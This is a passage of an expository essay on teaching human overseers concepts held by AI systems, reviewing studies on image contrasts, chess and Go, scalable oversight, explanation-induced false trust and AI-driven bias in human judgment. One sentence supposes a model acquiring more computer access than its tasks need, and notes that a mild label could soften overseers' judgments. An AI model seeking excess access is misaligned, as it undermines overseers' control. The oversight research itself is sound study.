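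The models that wrote the explanations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, date from early 2025. Newer models may well write better explanations, but these would still have to be tested on human learners. The task was also easier to explain than most machine concepts would be. People have long known that splitting the possibilities in half is a good strategy, so an expert could explain it in a few sentences. No expert could write such an explanation for a concept that no person has.

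### Birds, butterflies and black holes

A teacher may do better to show a difference that is hard to describe. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt at this in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*. They took photographs of two bird species and searched for a patch in each, so that copying the second bird's patch over the first's would push an image classifier toward the second species. If the patches showed the beaks, learners knew to compare beaks.

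In each session, graduate students in machine learning practiced telling two species apart on nine training images and were then tested on five images. Sessions averaged less than four minutes. After a wrong answer in training, some students saw the two patches, some saw a heat map of the regions that mattered most to the classifier, and some were told only that they were wrong. Students shown patches averaged 78.8% on the test, compared with 74.3% for those shown heat maps and 71.1% for those given no explanation.

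These differences are uncertain because the study had only 26 students. Researchers usually look for significance at the 95% level, but the advantage of patches reached only 87% over no explanation and 51% over heat maps. In a smaller study, nine people who knew no machine learning averaged 72.4% with the patches and 61.7% without them. Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that the patches helped, but they provide almost no evidence that patches are better than heat maps.

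People seem to learn better when the contrasted patches show the same body part. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) noticed that the earlier method sometimes matched one bird's wing with another bird's head. Their method favored matching parts. They had 25 people learn to distinguish 155 pairs of species. On randomly chosen images, learners averaged 80.5% with the new patches and 76.7% with the old ones.

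The gap was much larger, 82.1% against 64.3%, on images where the new method matched body parts much better than the old one. This suggests that people learn little from a badly matched contrast, but it doesn't show the typical benefit, because Vandenhende and colleagues chose these images to exaggerate the difference between the methods. Since every learner saw a patch, we can't tell whether the badly matched ones were useless or made people worse.

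In *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025) changed the whole image instead of pointing to a patch. Their system, DIFFusion, can turn a picture of a monarch butterfly into one of a viceroy, a very similar-looking species, while keeping the rest of the picture close to the original. The learner watches a video of the change. Ideally, only the features that distinguish the two species change during the video.

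DIFFusion represents each image as a list of numbers, c. To find the direction from monarchs to viceroys, it subtracts one average from the other:

Δc = (average c of the viceroys) − (average c of the monarchs)

new c = (old c) + ωΔc

The number ω sets how far to move in that direction. An image generator then redraws the picture using the new c. It starts from noise that would reproduce the original picture if c had not changed, so the butterfly's pose and surroundings mostly stay the same. Δc works as a concept vector, and the video shows people what it stands for without anyone having to name it. The system doesn't need many examples, since the edits stayed about as close to the originals with 50 images per category as with more.

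In the teaching experiment, three groups of ten people studied for three minutes and then sorted 50 images into two categories. One group studied ordinary images of both kinds, another watched videos made with the best rival method, and the third watched DIFFusion's videos. On the butterflies, the groups averaged 61.6%, 62.8% and 87.8% correct, respectively, where guessing would give 50%. On simulated images of black holes, they averaged 78.6%, 77.2% and 90.8%.

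By Michie's measure, DIFFusion's videos raised scores 26 points above self-study for the butterflies and 12 for the black holes, or roughly 1.5 and 1.2 standard deviations. Narrow tests taken right after a lesson tend to inflate effects, and groups of ten make the estimates imprecise. But the rival videos did not help, so the benefit of DIFFusion's videos probably came from their cleaner contrast and not just from watching an image change. Scores varied widely after ordinary images, whereas nine of the ten people who watched DIFFusion's butterfly videos scored above 80%.

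Physicists know which of two kinds of simulation produced each black hole image because they ran the simulations, but according to Chiquier and colleagues, they had no established description of how the images differ. DIFFusion's videos drew attention to how evenly bright the faint wisps of gas are and how prominent the ring of light is, features that the experts had not identified. If the experts had indeed missed them, people with three minutes of training learned to use a distinction that textbooks could not have taught. They could evidently see much of it without help, since they reached 79% with ordinary images alone.

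Subtracting averages picks up every difference between two sets of images, including irrelevant ones. In images of two grasses, DIFFusion changed the backgrounds more than the plants, because one species grows in dry places and the other in humid ones. A learner would have learned to tell the grasses apart by their backgrounds, and would still have scored well on a test made from similar photographs.

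The direction also shows how the categories differ in general, but a particular model may not rely on that difference. Teaching an overseer why a model made a decision would require starting from that decision, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero's preferred and rejected lines.

Most of these studies measured how much an explanation helped beyond examples alone, which allows a rough comparison of teaching methods. The best image contrasts helped a lot, whereas machine-written text had no measurable benefit. The subject must account for part of this difference, since people can see how two butterflies differ but can't see a strategy for testing circuits. Still, it seems sensible to start with examples and add contrasts wherever the concept is visible. A text explanation is worth adding once someone has shown that it helps real learners.

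For a language model, the equivalent of a morphed butterfly might be two plans that are identical except for the feature that makes the model score one higher. Such pairs would be hard to write, because changing one step of a plan often changes later steps. They would also take longer to compare than two pictures.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have studied superhuman programs for years, so their games can show long-term effects that a short experiment can't. They began soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, when strong programs became widely available and players could use them to check any position at home. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of about 5.8 million moves professional players made from 1950 to 2021, scoring each move by comparing it with the choices of a strong Go program.

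The professionals played better after superhuman programs arrived. They also made more moves that had not appeared in earlier games, and such moves became more strongly associated with good play. The data cover millions of moves, so chance is very unlikely to explain these changes. But the professionals all got access to the programs at about the same time, so there is no comparable group of players who went without. Other changes in training may have contributed, although the timing makes the programs the most likely cause.

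It is hard to tell whether players understood the new ideas or copied them. Since a program scored the moves, a player who memorized the openings it rates highly would score better without understanding them. A move that is new to the record of human games doesn't prove understanding either, because the player may have copied it from a program.

Copying works best at the start of a game, when the same positions come up repeatedly. Later, nearly every position is new, and players have to rely on general ideas and their own calculation. Better play in the middle of the game is therefore stronger evidence of understanding than better openings are. Good replies to an opponent who leaves the memorized line are also stronger evidence, because a professional who had only copied the opening would be more likely to go wrong there.

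The same problem arises in chess. Schut and colleagues mention that people who studied AlphaZero's games noticed that it often pushed pawns near the edges of the board. Any player can copy this habit, and researchers can easily count how often players do so, but understanding the idea also requires knowing when not to push the pawn.

Go players can win games with a copied move even if they don't know why it works. Copying would help overseers little, because they already have the model's answer and need to judge whether it is good. The Go evidence is encouraging about what experts can absorb from a machine over several years of full-time work, but it is less informative about how quickly they can understand what they absorb.

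### Teaching by conversation

A learner who studies examples, images or a fixed text can't ask questions. In the second phase of the chess trial, the grandmasters could read AlphaZero's line for each puzzle but couldn't ask about other moves. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero responds, which would at least show them why their preferred plan fails.

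Kim and colleagues go further and propose that models teach their concepts in conversation. The model would keep track of what the learner knows and offer help unprompted as well as answer questions. They imagine a version of AlphaZero built on a language model. The system might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play. It would then introduce a concept under an invented name, such as "super_chess_37", and write puzzles that the player could solve only with some guidance. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky called this range of difficulty the zone of proximal development and thought people learn most within it.

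A conversation with a tutor might have helped with the overthinking in the grandmaster trial. When a player mentioned AlphaZero's move and then rejected it, the tutor could have asked why and gone straight to the disputed line. With a fixed set of puzzles, that player gets the same training as someone who never saw the move.

Kim and colleagues give the chess lesson as a hypothetical example and report no experiment with it. Other researchers have tested parts of the idea separately. The trials in schools and universities showed that AI tutors can teach familiar subjects through conversation. Hewitt and colleagues got language models to describe newly trained words, but checked the descriptions only on models. Neither kind of study shows that a person can learn an unfamiliar concept by talking to the model that has it.

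One obstacle is that a model may be unable to explain what it does. Kim and colleagues compare models to native speakers, who speak fluently but struggle to teach the rules of their language. AlphaZero doesn't produce language, so a separate language model might have to interpret its moves. In the trial by Ai and colleagues, language models similarly explained a strategy that another program had found, and people learned no more from the explanations than from examples. In a conversation, learners could at least say what they found unclear. But if the language model had misread AlphaZero's plan, its answers might only repeat the mistake in more detail.

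A tutor's claims would be easier to check if the tutor had to apply them to particular cases. If it says that super_chess_37 calls for a pawn push in a new position, the learner can run AlphaZero on that position and see whether it pushes the pawn. Kim and colleagues recommend a similar exchange, in which the learner poses hypothetical cases and both sides gradually work out what the model is doing. These checks would work less well for a language model's concepts if there were no separate record of when the concepts apply.

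Conversations are also hard to evaluate because every learner gets a different lesson. Kim and colleagues suggest having the model write a summary at the end, which other people could examine and correct. They also suggest using language models in place of human learners during development, since human trials are slow and expensive. The trial by Ai and colleagues is a reason for caution, because the models' grades did not predict what people learned. A model that acts as a learner and takes a test might predict human learning better than one that only grades explanations, but researchers would have to confirm this with people.

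A fair trial could have two groups of strong players study the same AlphaZero positions, one with only the lines of play and the other with a tutor as well. Both groups would need the same number of hours, because talking with the tutor takes time that a player could otherwise spend on more positions.

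## Testing whether a concept was learned

A trial comparing two ways of teaching a chess concept needs a good final test, because a poor one could make either method look successful. The grandmasters' scores rose from 25% to 46%, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the lesson.

### A procedure

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a lesson on one of AlphaZero's concepts works. They could proceed as follows:

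1. Collect positions that illustrate the concept and split them at random into a set for the lesson and several sets for testing. Vary the order of the test sets between learners, so that a set that happens to be easy doesn't always come last.
2. Have every learner solve one test set before any teaching, as a baseline.
3. Give the lesson to a random half of the learners. Have the other half spend the same number of hours on AlphaZero's solutions to positions that don't involve the concept.
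4. Test everyone on new positions, under supervision and without AI help.
5. Test everyone again, on further new positions, at least a week later.
6. Set a transfer task in which the concept takes a different form. For example, learners might read two written plans and say which one AlphaZero would prefer.

The effect of the lesson is the difference between the two groups on the later tests, after allowing for their baseline scores.

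Equal practice matters because people learn a good deal from examples alone. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes a study by Warren and colleagues that taught people to predict blood alcohol levels. Afterward, people who had seen counterfactual explanations (what would have to change for the result to be different) got 63.6% of new cases right, compared with 59.0% for the control group.

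An early benefit can also disappear with practice. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini model, with various kinds of AI help. As they gained experience, even the best kind stopped helping, and kinds that pushed them toward an answer made them worse at checking.

The test is delayed because gains in the tutoring trials shrank within a week, and supervised because some people in those trials used AI when told not to.

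### Predicting what the model will do

Machine concepts can be tested more directly, by showing the learner a new case and asking them to predict how the model will classify it. The learner doesn't have to put the concept into words, and the prediction can be checked against the model's actual output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) used a test like this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with a simple model that predicted the prices of New York apartments. Participants guessed the model's price for each apartment, and the researchers measured how far off the guesses were. Participants guessed best when they could see the model's formula and it used only two features.

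This test is weak because a learner can predict the model from a surface cue. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from translation into Spanish, where the translator has to choose a gender for "the doctor". If every doctor in a set of sentences is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form might represent either "doctor" or "male", and there is no way to tell which from those sentences. A learner who picked up the wrong concept would still predict the neuron perfectly on these sentences.

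The evaluator can separate the concept from the cue by adding sentences about female doctors and male nurses. In general, the test should contain equal numbers of cases with both the concept and the cue, with neither, with only the concept, and with only the cue. Someone who follows the cue will then score 50%, the same as guessing. If the cue and the concept agreed in 90 cases out of 100, that person would score 90% and seem to have mastered the concept.

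This only works for cues that the evaluator has thought of. One way to find others is to ask the learners who scored highest what they were looking at, then build cases where that cue misleads. Sometimes the model follows the cue too, which means the learner understood the model correctly and the evaluator was wrong about what the concept was.

A person can predict a system's behavior correctly for the wrong reason, as happened in a trial with a real self-driving car. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes a module that translates the car's internal activity into familiar concepts, such as "close to cyclist", and makes the car use those concepts to choose its path. The car reliably stopped near a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed it had detected the cyclist. According to MIT News' *System helps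 humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the concepts showed that it had not. The car had chosen a path that would have hit the cyclist, and only its emergency braking prevented a crash.

This driver would have been right every time if asked whether the car would stop, but a question about when it would start to brake might have exposed the mistake. The researchers also removed a traffic cone from a scene to see whether the car had been reacting to it.

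The evaluator can also keep the case the same and weaken or strengthen the concept's vector inside the model. The learner then predicts what the altered model will do. In the position where AlphaZero uses its bishop to provoke a pawn move, a learner who understood the concept might expect AlphaZero to put the bishop straight on e3 when the concept is weakened. A learner who relied on how the position looks would have no reason to expect a different move, because the position is the same.

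However, such changes are often unreliable. Lee and colleagues point out that altering one feature can affect several behaviors, or work on one input and fail on a very similar one. In one case, a feature that controlled refusals in chats did not carry over to ordinary web text. An evaluator should therefore try the change many times before using it in a test. Otherwise, learners could lose marks for failing to predict a fault in the method.

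### How many answers are enough

A test with too few answers will often miss a real effect. Its power is the chance that it detects a difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers in the two groups, and the researchers use the usual 5% threshold for significance, then:

answers needed per group ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

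The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Telling 25% from 46% requires 7.84 × (0.188 + 0.248) ÷ 0.044, or about 80 answers in each group. If each person solves 12 puzzles, seven people per group would be enough.

But the formula assumes that all the answers are independent. Answers from one person usually aren't, since a strong player tends to do well on all 12 puzzles. To correct for this, multiply the number of answers by

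1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With 12 answers each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.1 and each group needs 14 people. With a correlation of 0.3, it needs 29.

Even this is optimistic, because the grandmasters' rise from 25% to 46% may include the effect of practice. Suppose equal practice alone would have brought a comparison group to 36%. The lesson would then account for only 10 points, and detecting that takes about 375 independent answers per group, or 66 people per group at the lower correlation. Recruiting 132 of the world's best chess players is unrealistic, so a trial of this size would have to use ordinary strong players. It would test the teaching well, but would give only weak evidence about whether the concept is new to people in general.

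Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues planned for this by running a small pilot, working out how many people they would need to detect a difference of $50,000 with 80% power, and recruiting 1,250 for their first experiment. They also analyzed the results with a statistical model that allowed for some people guessing consistently high and others consistently low.

### Does understanding a model help people catch its errors?

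An overseer could pass all of these tests and still approve bad decisions. The clearest evidence comes from the apartment experiments, which involved 3,800 people in total. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula were less likely to correct this price than people who couldn't. The result was the same in a second experiment with lower prices.

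The formula seems to have distracted people from the odd apartment. When the researchers pointed out in a note that the apartment was unusual, the difference essentially disappeared. In another experiment, participants first priced all the apartments themselves. Those who later saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than participants shown the formula had in the earlier experiment. This suggests that overseers should judge a case before looking at the model's answer. Researchers should also measure error-catching separately from prediction, since people who predict a model well don't necessarily notice when it is wrong.

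Researchers studied how people check AI systems well before anyone tried to teach people concepts from machines. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching, in which a model is better at a task than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people use the model to try to get reliable answers without consulting the experts, who then judge how well they did. The ordinary people stand in for future overseers of systems that nobody can fully check.

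Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using published answer keys in place of experts. People answered exam questions from many subjects, and questions about a long story that they had only five minutes to consult. They could chat freely with a language model that often made mistakes.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
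|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, partly because they learned to question it well. Some asked about each answer choice in a separate conversation so that the model's earlier mistakes would not influence its next reply.

The final results included only four people per task, though, because the researchers had removed one unusually strong person from each group of five. They also showed participants the correct answer after every question, which real overseers would not get. Even on exam questions where the group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time.

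The participants also learned to use the model rather than to understand a concept inside it. No study has taught people a concept taken from a model and then shown that they oversee that model better. The self-driving car work comes closest, since knowing why the car stopped would let a driver slow down or take over sooner. In larger online studies, the same kind of explanation helped people predict what the car would do, and the 2024 version reported an effect of 1.58 SD among 120 people. But everybody already had the concepts, and the main result was better prediction.

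### Explanations, trust and accuracy

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested concepts on people making decisions with models that first predicted human-defined concepts and then used them to reach an answer. In one study, 12 dermatology specialists and trainees each judged 10 images of skin conditions. They could see which concepts the model had detected, such as "plaque" or "scale", and correct them with a slider.

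The model was right on 70% of these images. Participants who made no corrections agreed with it 82% of the time, which suggests that they trusted it too much. Those who made corrections agreed with its original diagnosis 66% of the time. Yet both groups were about equally accurate, at 78% and 79%. Only 14 of the 93 corrections changed the model's diagnosis, so the doctors and the model apparently weighted the same concepts differently. Twelve people are too few to rule out a useful benefit.

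In the other study, 104 people played the card game Blackjack while a model suggested moves. People who saw the model's concepts chose the best move more often than those who saw only its suggestion (91% against 85% with an accurate model, and 81% against 78% with a less accurate one). The combined difference was just significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.042), which checks only for improvement, and would not have been significant on the usual two-tailed test. Letting people correct the concepts produced no significant gain. People who saw the concepts also agreed with the model more often, so part of the benefit may have come from following good advice rather than catching bad advice.

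To tell these apart, researchers have to report how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did so with hard science and mathematics problems that the participants mostly could not solve. Each participant judged eight answers from a language model, half of them wrong. There were 25 people in each of five groups, which saw different things alongside the answer:

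| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this better for one-sided arguments, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points but did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Arguments on both sides look best for catching errors, but each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the drop in acceptance of those answers from 54% to 47% could easily be chance.

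The participants judged answers less accurately when they found the full reasoning helpful. In those cases they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgments were correct, compared with 67% when they found the reasoning unhelpful. An evaluator who only asked overseers whether a lesson had helped could therefore get the wrong answer.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found a similar pattern when people read chains of reasoning that contained deliberate errors. People who trusted the reasoning more tended to detect fewer errors (correlation −0.45). When people missed an error, they trusted the reasoning almost as much as reasoning without errors.

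The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues was more encouraging. The AI was right on 88% of the sentences and individual people on 75%, but people did better on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. Giving people just those sentences brought overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when they could also see the evidence the AI had found. People relied on the AI too much when they were shown its verdict, explanation and confidence, but not when they were shown only the evidence. This again favors letting overseers apply a concept to the raw material before they see the model's conclusion.

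Human review of AI is also largely untested in practice. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI in investigations that use public sources, notes that nearly everyone recommends human oversight but almost nobody has measured when it catches errors. The only directly relevant evidence it found was a very small study in which experts judged deliberately misleading threat reports genuine as often as real ones.

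The missing experiment on concept teaching would not be hard to design. Researchers could follow the procedure above and then have both groups review the model's decisions, including some rare and serious mistakes. They would need a way to identify the mistakes without relying on the model. In chess, a much longer computer search could find them. For a language model, researchers could start with a concept that experts have and most people lack, as in sandwiching, and the experts could grade the reviews. The lesson would have worked if the taught group rejected more of the wrong decisions without rejecting more of the right ones.

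### Language models as stand-in learners

In the circuit experiment, language models' grades did not predict what people learned from explanations. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny and colleagues replaced the human participants with models. They adapted five earlier human studies, including Warren's on blood alcohol, and ran them with 14 models to see whether the models ranked the kinds of explanation in the same order as people had.

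For the teaching study, 13 of the 14 models gave rankings that correlated positively with the human one, and eight matched it exactly. This is better than chance but less impressive than it sounds, because the study had only three conditions, so a random ranking would match one time in six, and the models probably share many tendencies. Agreement was weaker on a task where participants used explanations to improve a model, and two of Anthropic's Claude models tended toward the opposite order from people.

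The method also predicts only which explanation will work better, not how much better. A company deciding whether a lesson is worth an overseer's time needs to know the size of the benefit. Kenny and colleagues found that rankings are most reliable when the explanations are very different in kind and the gaps between them are large, so models may be least useful for choosing between two similar lessons. They recommend using models to narrow the options and then testing with people.

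It is also hard to find a model that has not already learned the concept. Language models have probably read the formula for blood alcohol, so the researchers replaced it with invented data and meaningless labels. Researchers could not disguise a machine concept this way if the stand-in model had already learned it during training. Kim and colleagues also suggest using stand-in models, but they say researchers still need to measure results on real tasks, such as whether people can debug a model faster.

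## How an AI teacher can shape which concepts people hold

A learner who passes a well-designed test has learned the concept the lesson taught. But someone chose that concept, named it and decided which examples would mark its boundary. The faster a tutor can teach concepts, the more these choices influence which concepts people use to think.

### Two examples and a cut-off

Suppose cases have whole-number scores from 1 to 10, and a learner has to find the cut-off above which the answer is "yes". If the cut-off is 4.5, a learner who sees labeled cases in random order will need about seven, on average, to see both 4 and 5. A learner who can choose which cases to ask about will need three or four, by halving the remaining range each time. A teacher who knows the answer can show the learner the cut-off with two examples, 4 labeled "no" and 5 labeled "yes". On a scale from 1 to 1,000, the learner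 would need about 667 cases in random order or about 10 by halving, but the teacher would still need only two.

The teacher could just as easily label 6 "no" and 7 "yes", and the learner would be just as confident in a cut-off of 6.5. The label on 6 would be false, so the learner might discover the error by checking that case elsewhere. But a teacher can cause the same error using only true labels. If the teacher shows that 4 is "no" and 9 is "yes", a learner who guesses that the cut-off lies halfway between them will also settle on 6.5 and get 5 and 6 wrong.

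Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, describe a formal model of teaching by example that comes from cognitive science. The teacher prefers examples that will make the student believe the concept, and the student takes this preference into account:

P_teacher(e | c) ∝ P_student(c | e)^α

P_student(c | e) ∝ P_teacher(e | c) × P(c)

Here e is an example, c is a concept, P(c) is the probability the student gave c beforehand, and α sets how strongly the teacher favors the most convincing examples. The first rule works equally well whether or not c is correct. Under the second, trust speeds up learning because a student who assumes the teacher is trying to help can draw conclusions from the choice of example as well as from its label. The same assumption makes the student easier to mislead.

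To see whether a machine could learn to teach this way, Milli and colleagues trained one neural network to teach another by picking two examples. For the concept "red", it picked a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one, which had only their color in common. The researchers then tested 80 people. Those who saw the network's examples sorted new images correctly 76% of the time, compared with 71% for those who saw random examples. On a harder task, where the right answers clustered around two different line lengths, the scores were 18% and 8%. Many people seem to have assumed that there was only one cluster, unlike the student network that the teacher was trained on.

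Choosing examples made a bigger difference in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues, 2018). People studied 20 eye scans and then sorted 20 new ones into three categories, with about 40 people in each group. Those who studied random scans with correct labels averaged 51% correct. Highlighting the important part of each scan raised this to 63%, choosing the scans carefully raised it to 65%, and doing both raised it to 72%.

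The same method backfired on handwritten Chinese characters. People who studied the chosen images scored 46%, while people who studied random images with highlights scored 59%. Nearly everyone got the fourth chosen image wrong, an odd-looking version of the character they had just seen, and they did worse on that character afterward. When the researchers rebuilt the method around people's judgments of which characters look alike, the score rose to 65%. A teacher's control therefore depends on how well it can predict how a learner will interpret an example. Tutors that follow a student through months of exercises should get better at this than a program that picks one sequence for everybody.

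### Where the boundary falls

A teacher also decides which concepts to cover, what to call them and what to leave out. An AI system that labels cases while people work can change where they draw a concept's boundary, even without giving lessons.

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had people sort images of invented tissue samples made up of dark and light cells. Samples with more dark cells were positive and those with more light cells were negative. (Half of the participants learned the opposite rule.) After everyone had practiced the rule, some people saw labels from a supposed AI system. The labels were right except for samples with 40% dark cells, which the system always called positive. This in effect moved the cut-off from 50% to somewhere between 30% and 40%.

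In an experiment with 199 people, the researchers switched the AI off after 60 samples. People who had used it then misjudged 18% of the samples with 40% dark cells, compared with 5% for people who had worked alone throughout. They also gave the AI's kind of answer to 58% of samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, compared with 43% for the other group. The AI had never labeled samples like these, so people had not simply memorized its answers.

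A further experiment, with 197 people, found a stronger effect. One group had an error rate of 37% with the AI and still 33% after they stopped using it. Another group worked alone first, which Vicente and Matute had hoped would protect them, but their error rate rose from 7% to 37% when they started using the AI. About four in five participants noticed that the AI made mistakes.

These people knew the rule and could apply it almost perfectly without help. An overseer learning an unfamiliar concept would not have such a rule. But the researchers tested people within minutes, and Vicente and Matute acknowledge that some may just have been slow to start looking carefully again. Scores also varied widely, so a minority who followed the AI closely may account for much of the average.

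Such a bias can also build up. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked 50 people whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers labeled the groups sad 65% of the time. Because people's answers were inconsistent, the network could match more of them by choosing the more common answer more often. When the researchers trained it on random answers with the same slight bias, it labeled every group sad. When they trained it on correct answers with the same bias, the bias did not grow.

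Fifty new people then did the task, first alone and then with the network. With the network, they answered each trial, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Alone, they said "sad" 49.9% of the time. With the network, the share of "sad" among their first answers rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer to that trial, so their own judgment must have shifted. A different group, who saw other people's answers instead of the network's, showed no reliable shift.

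The same process can improve judgment. In a task about moving dots, working with an accurate program improved people's accuracy about as much as working with a biased program increased their bias. But participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more. Overseers' own reports would therefore be a poor measure of how much a tutor has influenced them.

### What a concept is called

People also pick up an AI system's words, usually without noticing. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms for various things, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, people described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and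 the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

Something similar happened in ordinary conversation. In work since extended to April 2026, Yakura and colleagues analyzed 824,634 podcast episodes of unscripted talk. They compared the use of each word that ChatGPT favored with a baseline built from other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In science and technology podcasts, the use of "delve" was about 44% above its baseline 13 to 18 months after the release, but later fell to 15% below it. People seem to have avoided the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models also use it less. The use of other words that ChatGPT favored, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", has stayed elevated.

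A name should matter more when the concept is new, because learners will use it to guess about cases the lesson didn't cover. Swapping "mug" and "cup" changes nobody's concepts, since the words already mean much the same thing. But suppose a model tends to obtain more access to computers than its tasks require. Overseers who learned to call this "preparation" would probably let more borderline cases through than overseers who learned to call it "overreach", even if both groups had studied identical examples. The vocabulary experiment suggests that people would adopt whichever name the tutor used, though it did not test whether the name would affect their judgments. An invented word, of the kind Hewitt and colleagues propose for machine concepts, would at least start without associations.

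### Concepts that everyone learns and concepts that nobody meets

A popular tutor may also make its learners more alike. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) followed 52,000 players for over five years on the chess site Lichess, where anyone can have a program review a finished game and show the best move in each position. Keener players ask for more reviews, so comparing players who used the feature with those who did not would be misleading. To study variety, Riedl and Bogert used 42 major updates to the site as natural experiments. Players did not choose when the updates came, so differences in keenness are unlikely to explain the changes that followed.

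Riedl and Bogert found that feedback from the program narrowed players' repertoires and led them toward the same strategies. Players who used the feedback improved more, but there was no average effect on learning after accounting for motivation. Stronger players used the feedback more often and benefited more from it, so the gap between strong and weak players grew.

Variety is more important among overseers than among chess players, who lose nothing of value when they all drop a bad opening. Overseers can catch one another's mistakes only if they make different ones. Suppose that three reviewers each miss 20% of a model's bad decisions. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.8% of the bad decisions (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If they all learned the same faulty concept from the same tutor, they may all miss the same 20%.

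Models also learn from people, which could make a loss of variety hard to reverse. According to the lock-in hypothesis, which Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2025, models learn beliefs from people and repeat them back, and later models learn from people who have absorbed those beliefs. After enough rounds, a few beliefs, some of them false, might crowd out the rest.

Glickman and Sharot tested only one round of such a loop, from people to a network and on to other people, and did not train a second network on the second group's answers. Their results also suggest that the loop can correct itself. People who did the task alone lost most of their initial bias with practice, and a network trained on correct answers was almost unbiased. Neither correction is guaranteed with a machine concept, because there may be no way to check answers except against the model, and people who learned the concept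 from the model would have little independent sense of where it applies. If a developer then trained the next model on these people's judgments, it could repeat the first model's mistakes, which would now look like human agreement.

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that people may not notice this kind of narrowing. They compare science that relies heavily on AI to a field planted with a single crop, which is efficient but easily wiped out by one disease. They describe a monoculture of knowing, where questions that suit AI tools displace questions that don't, and a monoculture of knowers, where the viewpoint built into a tool replaces the different viewpoints of many researchers.

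According to Messeri and Crockett, each monoculture comes with an illusion. Scientists think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can test, or they think a tool is neutral when it reflects its makers' viewpoint. A third illusion, of explanatory depth, occurs when people think they understand something more deeply than they do. In experiments, people who looked up explanations online overestimated their own knowledge, and so did students who had answered test questions with help from AI.

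The claims about monocultures are more of a forecast. Messeri and Crockett support this forecast with earlier cases. For example, social scientists relied more on questionnaires once online studies became popular, because questionnaires are easy to put online. Messeri and Crockett don't show how far AI has already narrowed science, and competition between research groups may limit the narrowing.

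Still, the illusion of having explored everything is a serious worry for concept teaching. A course's tests will eventually show that a learner has misunderstood a concept, but not that the course left one out. An overseer who has mastered fifty concepts could easily assume that those are the fifty that matter. Some omissions are unavoidable. A course limited to concepts that pass a teachability filter, like the one Schut and colleagues used, would cover what is teachable, which may be quite different from what is important.

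### How different is an AI teacher?

Every teacher shapes their students' concepts, and whoever writes a standard textbook does so for millions of people. No school has been perfectly neutral, so it would be unreasonable to require that of AI tutors.

However, people do seem to defer more to AI than to other people. In the experiment with faces, people changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and only 11% of the time when a person did. Glickman and Sharot then swapped the labels. People changed their answer 32% of the time when human answers were labelled as an AI's, and 17% of the time when an AI's answers were labelled as human, so much of the effect came from what people believed about the source. Deferring to an AI system makes sense if it is usually right, but people will also tend to accept its mistakes. These may be hard to check if only one model has the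 concept, whereas a student with a bad biology teacher can read another book.

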